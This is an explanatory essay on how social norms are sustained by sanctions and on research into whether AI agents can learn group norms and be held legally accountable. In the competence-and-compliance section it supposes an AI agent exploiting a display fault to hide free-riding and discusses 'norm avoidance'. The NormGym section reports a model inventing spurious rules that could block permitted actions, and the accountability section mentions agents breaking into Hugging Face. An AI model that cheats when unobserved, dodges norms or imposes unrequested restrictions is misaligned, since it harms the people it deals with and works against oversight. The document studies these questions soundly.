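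Without silly rules, a member can learn more about the share of punishers only by taking part in interactions where she might lose 1. If silly interactions are added until they make up nine in ten, she sees ten bystanders for every important interaction and still faces important ones as often as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if punishers lose nothing by punishing, members' loss from uncertainty about the share of punishers falls toward zero as the share of silly interactions approaches 1. If only one interaction in 10,000 were important, a member could watch 100 bystanders with about a 1% chance of facing an important interaction.

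But punishers lose a small amount in each interaction by signalling that they will punish. When 60% of members are punishers, the average victim under an important rule gains 0.2. A member is the victim half the time, so she gains an average of 0.1 per important interaction. If a punisher loses 0.02 each time she signals, then in a group without silly rules she loses less than she gains. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, she signals ten times for each important interaction and loses 0.2, so she would do better to leave the group.

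The simulations, which used groups of 100 members, support this. When members were already confident that 60% were punishers and the signalling cost was 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their size. Silly rules helped when members had lost that confidence and the signalling cost was low. About 75% of the groups in which nine in ten interactions involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members were actually punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count as an advantage because staying left members worse off.

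In this model, silly rules help when enforcing them takes little effort and members have reason to doubt whether others will punish. Two assumptions may make the rules look better than they are. The model first assumes that anyone who punishes a silly breach also punishes an important one. A real village might mock a man's feathers but ignore his thefts, and the mockery would then give people false confidence that important rules are enforced. The model also assumes that only outsiders are in a position to obey or break the rules, so the group never bears the burden of compliance. The Awá bear that burden themselves, and their arrow-making takes up much of the day.

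Silly rules aren't much evidence for the model, because Boyd and Richerson's result predicts useless rules even if they help nobody. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) later studied such rules with artificial learners, and *Reading the Room* (2026) tested language models on 48 such norms.

### Enforcing a norm one doesn't believe in

In the model, someone who sees a bystander punish a breach learns only that the bystander punishes. In real life, people tend to infer that the bystander also approves of the rule. They may be wrong, and a whole group can make this mistake at once. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold one opinion but believe that most others hold the opposite. An example is the women who wear the veil because each thinks the others believe in it.

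Such a norm may survive, even though it seems fragile, if people scold those who question it. In Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, the illusion ends when a child laughs, but it might have lasted if the adults had scolded the child. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, proposed that people who only pretend to agree with a norm have a reason to scold dissenters, because it makes their agreement look sincere.

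In one experiment, 52 students tasted three wines. Two came from the same bottle, and the third was the same wine with vinegar added. Before rating the wines, each student saw ratings from four other tasters, whom the researchers had simulated. All four rated one of the identical wines far above the other, and 27 students also rated it higher. A fifth simulated taster then rated the two equally. When the students graded one another's skill as tasters in private, those who had gone along with the majority preferred the dissenter. When they graded in public, they preferred the tasters who had agreed with them. Students who had not gone along preferred the dissenter either way.

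If the majority had really persuaded the first group, that group should have marked the dissenter down in private too. A second experiment used a deliberately meaningless academic text instead of wine and gave similar results. In a third, 45 students guessed the private opinion of someone who had praised the text in public. On a ten-point scale, their guesses averaged 7.7 if he had also given a critic of the text a low mark, and 6.3 if he hadn't.

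The study had few students, and they lost nothing by marking someone down. In a pilot version where the majority praised the vinegar wine, students refused to agree, so people may need some doubt about their own judgment before they go along with a majority. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan also point out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that audiences are often quite sensitive to an enforcer's ulterior motives, so they are not always fooled.

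In *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005), Centola, Willer and Macy simulated how false enforcement, in which people enforce a norm they dislike, might spread from a few true believers to the majority. It couldn't spread when everyone was connected to everyone else, but when people saw only their immediate neighbours, it could start in one neighbourhood and move outward. Adding more true believers, or more links between distant people, made it less likely to spread.

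### Correcting the mistake

If people follow a norm because they misjudge one another's opinions, telling them the truth should weaken it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly decide whether their wives work. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 from the same area, where the average man was acquainted with 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed.

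The researchers told half the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the true number, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the men who had heard it had wives who had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. About 6% had wives who had interviewed for one, compared with 1% of the others. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had jobs.

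A separate experiment directly studied about 300 women whom a survey company was recruiting. They could make calls from home or earn 20% more by interviewing people in shopping malls. Some first learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for the work from 15% to 26%.

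These are large effects for a single sentence of information. Men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives had hardly misjudged it. Even so, about two thirds of the men who learned the true number took the gift card. A man can think that women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to. The information also corrected only one of Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation. The men learned what others approved of, but only 4% of men in the national survey had a wife working outside the home, so they still had little reason to think that others would act on their approval. Opinions may also be more divided on related questions. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicates the underestimation among students in Riyadh, but finds markedly different patterns when asking how women's work affects the family.

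### How many people it takes

A norm can also change because some people start behaving differently and others follow. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how many people this takes in a simple case. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the players paired off at random and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face, earning money if they matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

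Minorities succeeded in spreading the new name when they made up at least 25% of their group, and failed when they made up 21% or less. In the five groups where they failed, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the groups where the minority was between 25% and 27%, at least 72% were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

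A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how a quarter of a group can win over the rest. Suppose each ordinary player remembers her last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them used, choosing at random after a tie. If 21% of a large group always use the new name, about 1.5% of the ordinary players will switch because they happen to meet enough of its users. This makes the new name slightly more common, so a few more players switch, but switching levels off at about 2%. If 25% always use the new name, about 3.4% of the ordinary players switch at first, and each increase causes another until nearly everyone has switched.

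Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their players had no attachment to the old name, and nobody scolded them for dropping it. Sanctions can change the threshold a lot. Suppose a person gains 4 tokens by abandoning a norm and loses 10 tokens multiplied by the share of others who still keep it. She will abandon it once more than 60% of the others have. If the 10 tokens are reduced to 5, the threshold drops to 20%, and if they are raised to 20, it rises to 80%.

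*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested a model of this kind. In the experiment, people's preferences gradually turned against a norm, but anyone who broke it paid a penalty. The model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. This supports the idea of a tipping point, though not any particular percentage. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. False enforcement would make this worse, because it adds to the penalty and hides how many people want change.

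A committed minority can also introduce a harmful norm. Centola and colleagues suggest that governments could use this effect, and cite research on people the Chinese government has rewarded for anonymously steering social media discussions.

### Stable, beneficial and just

A norm can survive without being useful, and even a useful norm can be unfair, though people often assume otherwise. Racial segregation in the United States illustrates both points. For decades, law and custom in the South kept Black and white people apart in schools, on buses and in restaurants. In 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated how much other whites supported segregation, according to research that Bursztyn and colleagues cite.

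Sanctions and false beliefs about what others think can keep a norm in place whether or not it benefits anyone. Police, courts, employers and mobs long punished people who defied segregation, and whites who opposed it were less likely to say so if they thought they were alone.

Whether segregation benefited the group depends on who counts as the group. It reserved better schools and jobs for white people at Black people's expense. Adding up the gains and losses could show whether it made the South richer or poorer overall, but a net gain would not make it fair. The benefit of a norm that helps one group against another also depends on who is counted. Severe punishment of deserters makes Turkana raiders more effective, which may be good for the Turkana but not for the people whose cattle they take.

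Segregation would have been just as wrong if every white person had sincerely approved of it. Its critics, like the reformer who condemns the sale of debtors' children, were claiming that the practice was wrong, not that most people opposed it. In 1968, whites overestimated other whites' support for segregation, so publishing an accurate survey might have helped the critics. If whites had underestimated that support, publishing the same survey would have strengthened segregation.

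## Whether artificial agents can learn norms from sanctions

Someone who moves to a village where everyone burns 5 tokens a round has to learn the rule by noticing that people burn tokens and fine anyone who doesn't. She can't work it out by asking what would be good for the village. Even useful norms vary between groups in ways a newcomer couldn't deduce, such as which excuses a group accepts from a player who has kept her tokens. An artificial agent that joins a group is in the same position, however much its designers have taught it about norms in general.

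### Competence and compliance

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell formalise this task in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An agent has normative competence if it can detect sanctions, work out which acts provoked them and adjust its behaviour. It has normative compliance if it keeps to the community's classification of acts even when a breach would probably go unpunished, as Smith's impartial spectator would require.

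The account starts from a community where sanctioning is already stable. A classification C labels each act a in each situation s as permissible or impermissible. Each member i has a sanctioning scheme σᵢ, which gives the probabilities of her possible responses when she sees that act. In the public goods game, C might label keeping one's tokens impermissible unless one is ill, and under her σ Ann might fine an offender nine times in ten. A joint policy π* describes what everyone does, including how they sanction. It is an equilibrium if no member can do better by changing only her own conduct.

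An agent new to a community doesn't know which equilibrium the community is in. Each possibility is represented as θ = (C, σ, π*). The agent starts with a probability for each θ and revises these probabilities as it sees what people do and whom they sanction. Its reward combines ordinary payoffs with expected sanctions, so when choosing an act it has to consider both the reward and what it will learn.

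An agent might do well in one community by luck, because its habits happen to fit. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore define competence over a whole range of communities, described by a probability distribution μ. An agent is competent to within ε if it does nearly as well as an agent that knew each community's θ from the start. If V(π, θ) is what policy π earns in community θ and V*(θ) is the most that an informed agent could earn there, the condition is roughly

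E[V*(θ) − V(π, θ)] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over communities drawn from μ.

How small ε can be depends on how an agent can learn. Suppose a café's customers are expected to leave by only one of its three doors, each door is equally likely to be the right one, and using a wrong door brings a penalty of 20. A newcomer who can learn only by trying will use one wrong door on average before she knows the rule, so ε can't be below 20 for anyone who learns this way. If she can watch other customers leave first, she may learn the rule without being penalized.

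Compliance has a separate measure, sanction regret, which is the number of impermissible acts an agent commits beyond those it would commit under π*. Let vₜ be 1 if the agent's act at time t is impermissible and 0 if not, let v*ₜ be the corresponding value under π*, and let γ be a discount factor that gives later acts less weight. Sanction regret is then roughly the expected value of Σ γᵗ(vₜ − v*ₜ).

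An agent can be competent without being compliant. Suppose an AI agent is the fourth player in the public goods game for 100 rounds. Free-riding gains it 12 tokens per round, but the other three players will jointly fine a free-rider 18. The agent finds a fault in the display that lets it hide its contribution in 30 of the rounds, so it keeps its tokens in those rounds and contributes in the other 70. As long as the others keep contributing, it earns 360 tokens more than it would by always contributing, and even an agent that knew everything about the group from the start could not have earned more. It is therefore perfectly competent, but its sanction regret, ignoring the discount, is 30.

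An agent that contributed in all 100 rounds would have no sanction regret, but it would earn 360 tokens less than it could have, so by the formal definition it is less competent than the cheat. Training agents for competence alone would therefore teach them to exploit the fault.

Because sanction regret compares the agent with π*, it also detects cheating only when the agent cheats more than its neighbours. If all four players could hide their contributions in those 30 rounds, contributing would not be an equilibrium, so under π* they would all keep their tokens. The agent's sanction regret would then be zero.

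An agent can also avoid sanction regret by making sure a norm doesn't apply to it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls this "norm avoidance". For example, if the group excuses players who have no tokens available, an agent might lock its tokens away just before each round. One definition proposed in the paper counts non-compliance as norm avoidance only if the agent itself caused the norm to be set aside, so an agent that lost its tokens by accident would still be excused.

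### Early learners

Researchers first studied norm learning in machines with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to repeat those that earn reward. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used a foraging game in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, a 2020 preprint that led to a 2022 journal article. Some berries in the game were poisonous, but the harm came only after an agent had done many other things, so the agent could not easily connect it with the berry. A taboo on eating the poisonous berries helped because other agents punished the eater, which gave it another reason to stop.

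Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents learned more quickly and more stably to punish violations and to comply, probably because the second taboo gave them more violations to practise on while they were still learning to punish. This explanation differs from the silly-rules model, in which members use pointless rules to learn how many of their neighbours are punishers. The extra taboo improved outcomes in the middle stages of learning, so it may be of little use to agents that can train for long enough without it.

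In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021, journal version 2023), Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn for themselves what to punish. The agents played two games that required collective work: planting berries of one colour in the first and cleaning up pollution in the second. Each agent took on the colour of whatever it had last planted or cleaned, so the others could see what it had been doing. Agents could zap one another with a beam. One zap froze the target for 25 steps and marked it as having done something the others disapproved of. A second zap while the mark lasted removed the target for another 25 steps and took 10 points from it.

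Early in training, agents failed to contribute because too few others did, and later because they could benefit from others' contributions. Vinitsky and colleagues gave each agent a motive to punish in line with the group and a classifier that learned from public sanctions to label behaviour as approved or disapproved. Norms emerged in these populations and, under some conditions, made the agents better off. But the researchers built in the motive to punish, so the study does not help explain why anyone would punish when doing so leaves them worse off.

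The point penalty is also a poor model of how people sanction one another. Leibo and colleagues object that in reinforcement learning the designer fixes what a penalty is worth, whereas people have to learn from experience what counts as disapproval in their community.

Agents can learn a norm by watching others, even when nobody punishes anyone. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had agents use probability theory to infer rules from one another's conduct. For example, suppose a newcomer to the café thinks there is a 5% chance of a rule against using the left door. Without the rule, a third of customers would leave by that door, and with it only 5% would. If she sees ten customers leave and none uses the left door, the probability of a rule rises to about 65%. After 20 such customers, it is about 98%.

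She can infer a rule from what customers avoid only if she knows what they would do without one. If they avoid the left door because it opens onto a muddy yard, and she doesn't know that, she will infer a rule that doesn't exist. Seeing whether anyone gets into trouble for using the door would correct her much faster than seeing more people avoid it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan deliberately left sanctions out. They acknowledged that they had studied how agents learn what a norm requires and had left open what would motivate agents to follow it.

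Where a group has a classification institution, an agent can learn which institution to follow instead of learning each norm separately. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes an agent built to do this. An institution coordinates sanctions successfully when no agent could gain by punishing according to a different classification while everyone else uses the institution's. An agent that knows whether its neighbours follow the elders or the priest can check how that institution classifies cases the agent has never seen.

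### Fifty hidden norms

Language models already know a lot about human norms, so it is hard to tell whether they have learned a norm or remembered it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 50 invented norms that serve no purpose. Each governs a small simulated community in a place such as a café, bank or library, drawn as a grid. The 12 access norms restrict where people may go, for example by forbidding the left door. The 11 procedure norms restrict how people move, for example by allowing them to move only on even-numbered turns. The 16 coordination norms require people to queue in a particular shape, and the 11 allocation norms require them to share out something scarce, for example by seating people in orange shirts in one area and people in green shirts in another.

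A language model controls a newcomer who has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Simple planning programs control the other five to nine people, at least one of whom ignores the norm. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see for one step, and the newcomer also loses 20 points. Finishing both errands earns only 20 points, so breaking the norm never leaves the newcomer better off. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down its current guess after each step.

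Testing then begins with the newcomer's last written belief, which it can no longer change. For each norm there are three tests in the café where it learned and three in a different place, and the shortest route always breaks the norm. The newcomer passes if it completes both errands without a single violation, which Li and colleagues call joint success. These are the percentages of tests that the three strongest models passed in the café, along with those for GPT-5.6 Sol when the researchers simply told it the norm:

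| Model | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed more than twice as many tests when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering it. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its errands, which shows that the errands themselves were easy for it. Its joint success fell only slightly in unfamiliar places, to 51.3%. Four smaller open-weight models passed hardly any tests.

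People appeared to do better, with 88% joint success, but this figure counts only the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, an average of four people per norm. If each of four people had only a 41% chance of passing, at least one would pass on 88% of norms. The figure shows that people can solve the tasks, as Li and colleagues intended, but not that an average person would beat Opus 5.

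Li and colleagues also trained a conventional reinforcement learner separately on each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version completed every errand in the café but achieved only 6.7% joint success. With the penalties, it completed 10.7% of its errands and waited on more than half its steps. In about a fifth of tests, it only waited. An agent that stands still has no sanction regret under most of these norms, so an agent can also comply without being competent.

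### Learning from what happens to others

The models' stated beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw people comply. The stronger models improved quickly for about 50 steps and then mostly stopped, although they kept breaking the norm and being penalized. Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

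In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 that it must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Other people made 173 such moves over the next 56 steps without a penalty, but the model kept its belief until it received a penalty itself. An ideal Bayesian learner would have dropped the belief after a handful of those moves, because each should have brought a penalty if the rule were real.

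The experiment's design may explain part of this weakness. According to the appendix, the prompt stated in words when a model had received a sanction, but showed other people's sanctions only as marks in a picture. The model's memory held its last ten steps and up to five older ones that had brought a sanction. Each record noted whether the newcomer, but not anyone else, had received one. So by step 96 most of the 173 moves were no longer in its memory, though it could have revised its belief as they happened. Giving models an equally clear written record of everyone's sanctions would show how much of the difference remains.

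Even the best model, Opus 5, ended up believing many spurious rules. When Li and colleagues broke its final beliefs down into separate rules, they found that the norm neither stated nor implied 43% of them. In one case, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bends left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. Such additions may be harmless if they only make a newcomer more careful, but they are harmful if they stop it from doing something it needs to do and the community allows.

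Training helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether other people's moves broke a norm raised its accuracy on that task from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success in the full test stayed at zero. Training it to both judge and act raised joint success from zero to 13.7%, or seven of 51 tests, so one or two lucky passes would noticeably change the result. Its beliefs still barely changed when it saw what happened to others. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

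### Copying habits along with the norm

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues had a language model join a conversation without telling it the group's norm. This newcomer answers difficult multiple-choice questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two established members, also language models. The members reply only if the newcomer's message follows the norm, which may be to write more than 400 words or to use the made-up word "brimble" in place of "because". Otherwise they send "No response." Real groups also often punish strangers by ignoring them without saying why.

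A newcomer that simply kept a record of its last ten debates could not learn the 48 norms, even with a frontier model behind it, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues therefore added what they call a normative module, a separate component that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. They compared four designs:

- *Direct Edit* rewrites the message to resemble the members' messages, without stating any rule.
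- *Infer + Edit* writes down a rule based on the members' messages and then applies it.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps notes on what the newcomer and each member seem to believe about the norm, and revises them after each debate.
- *Contrastive* compares the members' messages with those of the newcomer's messages that the members refused to answer.

All four helped substantially, but the results varied widely with the type of norm and the model that ran the module. Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members harmless habits, such as writing in lowercase, that nobody enforced. The modules copied these habits too, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most. In one run, the norm required a certain symbol, but the module inferred that every message must also contain a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Designs that took refusals into account reduced this copying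 but did not eliminate it.

Children also copy useless actions, but they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. To test whether the modules would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues capped messages at 200 words and gave group members habits that used up many words, such as opening with a sonnet. Nearly all the newcomers got worse at both following the norm and answering the questions. With the model that had worked best until then, both measures fell by more than half. The modules kept copying even though they had information about the word limit.

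Li and colleagues got a more favourable result when they tested for copying in NormGym. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test and gave all the other people an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after each move. The model still passed every test on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. On one of the other two, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses.

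A sanction in NormGym carries much more information than one in the debates. A red X appears right after a particular move, on whoever made it, so a newcomer can see that people get an X for using the wrong door but not for pausing. A refusal in the debates applies to a whole message, which may have gone wrong in many ways. The members always follow the norm, so the newcomer never sees one of them refused. Once it copies everything they do, it always gets a reply and has no reason to drop any of it.

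The newcomer could still find out which habits matter. If one member writes in lowercase and the other doesn't, and both get replies, lowercase can't be compulsory. The newcomer could also drop one habit at a time and see whether the members still answer. With four candidate habits, it would learn the norm after a single refusal. Wynn and colleagues' modules did not reliably make either inference, although there was little reason to expect Direct Edit to, since it was designed to imitate the members' messages.

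The choice of models and measures also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues tested only one strong model, on norms it had already mastered, and checked whether it still passed. Wynn and colleagues used a small model as the newcomer, tried several others as modules, and counted every copied habit. Opus 5's many spurious rules suggest that Li and colleagues would have found more confusion if they had looked for it as Wynn and colleagues did. Together, the studies support a narrower conclusion than Wynn and colleagues' claim that current AI systems lack the capacity to discern socially enforced order. Models often fail to distinguish a norm from a habit when sanctions are vague, but at least one strong model can usually tell them apart when sanctions are clear.

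### What the tests leave out

Hadfield and Baek co-wrote both studies, and Hadfield also helped to write the definition of normative competence that the studies test and the theory of law behind it. One set of ideas about what a norm is has therefore influenced all of this evidence, which is natural in a young field. Tests by other teams cover only parts of the problem. Li and colleagues compare their benchmark with 15 others, some of which test whether models can apply familiar norms and others whether they can discover hidden rules, but none of the 15 includes sanctions. An independent team that repeated the debates with stronger newcomers, or NormGym with better records of other people's sanctions, would add more than another test by the same group.

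In some ways, both studies made norms harder to learn than they are in ordinary life. A new employee can ask a colleague where the queue starts, whereas the newcomers in these studies could only watch and try. After learning the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol followed it in about nine tests out of ten, so an agent that can ask may avoid most of the difficulty if people can put the norm into words. Many real norms also have a purpose, which a model could guess from its training.

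The tests are too easy in other ways. Each NormGym community has one fixed norm that its members never disagree about, whereas real communities enforce many norms at once and change them. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot trained on children's stories from 10 or 20 years ago could help preserve parenting norms that people have since abandoned. An agent that learns on the spot should do better, but only if it keeps revising its beliefs, and the models in NormGym mostly stopped revising theirs after 50 steps.

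The newcomers also could not enforce norms. In NormGym they could only move or wait, and in the debates only the established members could refuse to answer. Yet Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that artificial agents will have to help punish violations, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that breaks the law. Otherwise, they argue, people will have less reason to comply as agents replace human trading partners. An agent would then have to learn when to punish as well as what is wrong. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish some violations learn a general rule that they can apply to new ones.

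Neither study distinguishes competence from compliance. In NormGym, the penalty for each violation is larger than anything the newcomer could gain from it, so an agent that respects the norm should take the same routes as one that only avoids penalties. Experimenters could separate the two by adding a back room where the newcomer knows that nobody can see it and no penalty applies, and placing the shortest forbidden route through that room. They would also need to check that the newcomer thinks the norm applies there, because otherwise it might take the forbidden route out of ignorance.

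## Whether artificial agents can be held to account

A newcomer in NormGym lost 20 points when it broke a norm, which was possible only because the researchers had given it points. An AI agent that buys parts for a factory usually has no money of its own, and a supplier can't reduce its score. If the agent cheats the supplier, it isn't obvious what anyone could take away from it.

In a normative order, members of a group reliably avoid and punish the acts that the group classifies as wrong. An artificial agent can be a full member of one only if three things are true:

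1. The agent's conduct responds to sanctions.
2. People can identify whom to sanction, and that person or thing has something to lose.
3. The agent helps to enforce the group's standards on others.

Language models partly meet the requirement to respond to sanctions. In NormGym they learned from their own penalties, though much less from other people's. This learning happened within a single run. If an operator clears an agent's memory every night, the agent may repeat its mistake the next morning unless the operator changes its instructions or retrains it. In that case the operator, rather than the agent, responds to the sanction, and she will do so only if it reaches her.

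### Finding someone to sanction

Suppose the seller in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott model is an AI agent trading under its own name. An honest seller earns 114 tokens over two periods, and one who cheats a buyer and then faces a joint boycott earns 90. But if the agent can return under a new name, both buyers will trade with it because they won't recognize it. It then earns 90 tokens in the first period and 60 in the second. Those 60 are worth 54 in the first period, so the total is 144. The boycott fails unless the buyers can tell that the new seller is the old one, or find out who is behind both.

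One remedy is to hold the person or firm behind the agent liable. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that courts can do this under existing liability and property law, without giving agents any rights. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) offers historical support. It argues that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents may act without such a person. The article concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them, and that the central issue is enforcement.

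Fault can be hard to establish, because a court may find that nobody was negligent if a firm took reasonable care and its agent still defrauded a supplier. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) raises this problem for advanced agents, but considers existing law, possibly supplemented by strict liability, adequate for today's language models. Under strict liability the firm pays even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to keep unreliable agents away from risky work. Strict liability does not help a victim who doesn't know which firm to sue.

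The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 turned out to be OpenAI's. Hadfield and colleagues warn that future attacks could be harder to trace, for example if an agent without an owner runs on poorly monitored computers. They propose that agents register with a third party, which would record who is responsible for each one and issue an identifier. Like a car's number plate, the identifier would not reveal the owner's name, but a trading partner could ask the registry to trace it. Partners could ignore an agent's identity for a small purchase but demand proof of authorisation before a large transfer.

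A voluntary registry of agents needs no new legislation, but it will miss the agents that most need tracing unless others refuse to deal with unregistered ones. It also creates a store of sensitive information about who uses agents and for what. GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* expects websites to want ways of recognising legitimate agents, to avoid being flooded with AI content. It suggests that there is less commercial incentive to provide some features that protect users, such as low default spending limits, and that these may need government action.

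Knowing who owns an agent is of little use if the owner has no money to pay claims. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registry with three tiers, the highest of which requires a surety bond, meaning money set aside to cover claims. In the boycott example, the seller saves 30 tokens by cheating, so the threat of losing a bond of more than 30 would deter it if the buyers always discovered the cheating. If they discovered it half the time, the bond would have to be more than 60. The bond works even if the agent changes its name after cheating. But bonds tie up money, which large firms can spare more easily than small ones. Werbach also expects the registry to supply the information that insurers need to cover agents.

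Trading partners would also like to know beforehand whether an agent is likely to cheat. An outside body could test agents, certify those that passed and withdraw the certificate after a breach. Such a scheme would have little existing practice to build on. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* found that fewer than 20% of agent developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. A certificate can also become outdated as soon as the operator changes the agent's model or instructions.

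Records of past dealings are easier to collect than certificates, and an owner whose agent has a good record has a reason to protect it. But agents can be copied, which makes the records hard to interpret. If one of a thousand copies cheats, the other 999 run on the same model, so its conduct is stronger evidence about them than a man's theft is about his brother. Yet the copy may have cheated because of one customer's instructions, in which case boycotting every copy would hurt 999 owners who did nothing wrong. Hadfield and colleagues want registries to track how agents split, multiply and merge. People could then see which agents are related, but they would still have to decide how much one agent's misconduct should count against the others.

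### Agents as legal persons

Legal personhood can mean only that an entity can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons in this sense, and nobody concludes that they have feelings. AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have also banned AI personhood. Many sponsors of such bills give religious reasons, but since AI systems already had no legal rights, the bans mainly stop judges from recognising them as persons.

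AI Frontiers considers these bans premature. It draws on work by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help hold them accountable. An agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so the risk of a court taking those resources away might give it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it is conscious. Firms might also be more willing to deal with an agent they could sue.

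However, nobody has yet shown that legal penalties would influence an AI system in this way. Companies are weak evidence that they would, because a fine on a company works through managers and shareholders who fear for their jobs and money. Giving AI agents property rights could also help a rogue agent accumulate wealth, and an owner could try to avoid liability by passing it to an agent with nothing to lose.

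A bill in Ohio would go further than denying personhood. *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps*, a forum post, quotes a clause under which "any attempt to hold an AI system liable is void" and correctly objects that this would make agents impossible to sue. But nothing in the quoted clauses stops a victim from suing whoever deployed the agent. The clause would matter most to victims who can't find that person or prove they were at fault.

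Delaware and Argentina are considering a compromise in which the legal person is a company and an AI agent runs it. Delaware's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company". According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), the company could sue and be sued and would have to log its activities. Its single member, a person or a firm, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if the member failed to fund it or used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. These companies could operate only in a supervised trial, and officials could suspend them. Most individual tests could last no more than 24 months, according to Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The “AI Corporation”* (2026).

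Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are not neutral. Nay's company leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would sit on the committee that admits companies to the trial. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that legislators could take up the draft in January 2027, and that legal scholars question who would answer for the harm such companies do. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, objects that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable.

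The critics have a point that limited liability weakens a member's incentive to prevent damage. Suppose a member puts $50,000 into such a company, the officials accept this as adequate, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent will do $200,000 of damage. The member's expected loss is $5,000, but it would be $20,000 if he were personally liable. A safeguard that costs $10,000 and prevents the damage is therefore worth buying only if he is personally liable. Ordinary limited companies have the same problem, but their managers can also lose their careers or go to prison. A higher capital requirement or compulsory insurance would help.

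Reports differ on how much human involvement Argentina's bill on AI-run companies required when the government sent it to the Senate. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported in July that an automated company would need a human administrator and be liable for damage its AI caused. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, added that the bill required a human promoter with unlimited liability. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* cites researchers in Buenos Aires who found that the text allowed AI agents to serve as directors.

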